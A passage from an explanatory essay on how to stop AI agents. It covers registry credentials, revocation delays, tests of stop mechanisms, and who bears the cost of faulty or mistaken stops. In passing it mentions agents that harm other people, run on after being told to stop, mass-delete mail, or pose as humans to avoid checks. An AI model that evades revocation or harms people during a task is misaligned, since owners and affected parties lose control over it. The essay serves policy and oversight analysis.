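2. The agent receives a credential that states what it may do and when the credential expires.
3. Before dealing with the agent, another party's software checks the credential against the registry's record.
4. If the responsible person or a competent authority withdraws the agent's permission, the system notifies the other parties, whose software then turns the agent away. Credentials it has passed to helper agents stop working too.

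The agent may still be running after step 4, but it can't complete business with anyone who checks whether its credential has been revoked. A party that misses the revocation notice will accept the credential until it expires. If Gmail worked this way, a one-hour credential could allow up to 6,000 more deletions at the Mac mini's pace, and a five-minute credential up to 500.

Unlike ordinary token revocation, the scheme from Blycha and colleagues would record when each party received the revocation notice. Under common law, a person who dismisses an agent can still be bound by a deal it later makes with someone who reasonably didn't know about the dismissal. The record could settle who has to pay for a hotel room booked after the owner withdrew permission.

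If GitHub had required registration, a registry could have given Shambaugh someone to complain to. It might also have kept the owner's name confidential unless a court or regulator needed it. But an agent that poses as a person may never be checked. Blycha and colleagues also accept that the scheme can't stop someone from copying an open-weight model to unregistered hardware. They haven't yet tested the scheme in practice, and a patent application for a hardware version gives them an interest in it.

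### Facts, costs and power

Some of these disputes are about facts that can be tested. Testers can check whether a maker's stop ends background commands, as Khan did for developers' frameworks, or how long a service keeps accepting a revoked key, as Leon did for Google. Better experiments could also show whether a message on a website can stop harmful agents without stopping the others. Companies that say their stops already work could publish such tests.

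Other disputes would remain even if everyone agreed on the results. Shambaugh demands that agents be traceable, but some people want to run them anonymously for harmless reasons. Amazon and Perplexity could agree on how to identify an agent and still disagree about whether Amazon may refuse it. The maintainers of a free-software project could accept that its stop is inadequate and still object to paying for a better one.

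The party that can fix a fault most cheaply should generally have to do so. By that rule, the agent's maker should deal with background commands, the account service should fix slow revocation, and the operating system should provide a stop that doesn't depend on the agent program. The owner should decide when to stop an agent that affects only the owner's property. If an agent harms other people, as MJ Rathbun did, someone besides the owner should also be able to have it stopped.

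It is harder to decide who should pay for a mistaken stop, such as when a provider halts an agent in the middle of booking a flight and the fare doubles. A provider that must pay will hesitate to stop any agent, but if it never has to pay, it can stop agents on the slightest suspicion. Data on how often providers stop agents by mistake, or fail to stop them when they should, would help lawmakers choose between those risks, but lawmakers would still have to decide whose losses matter more.
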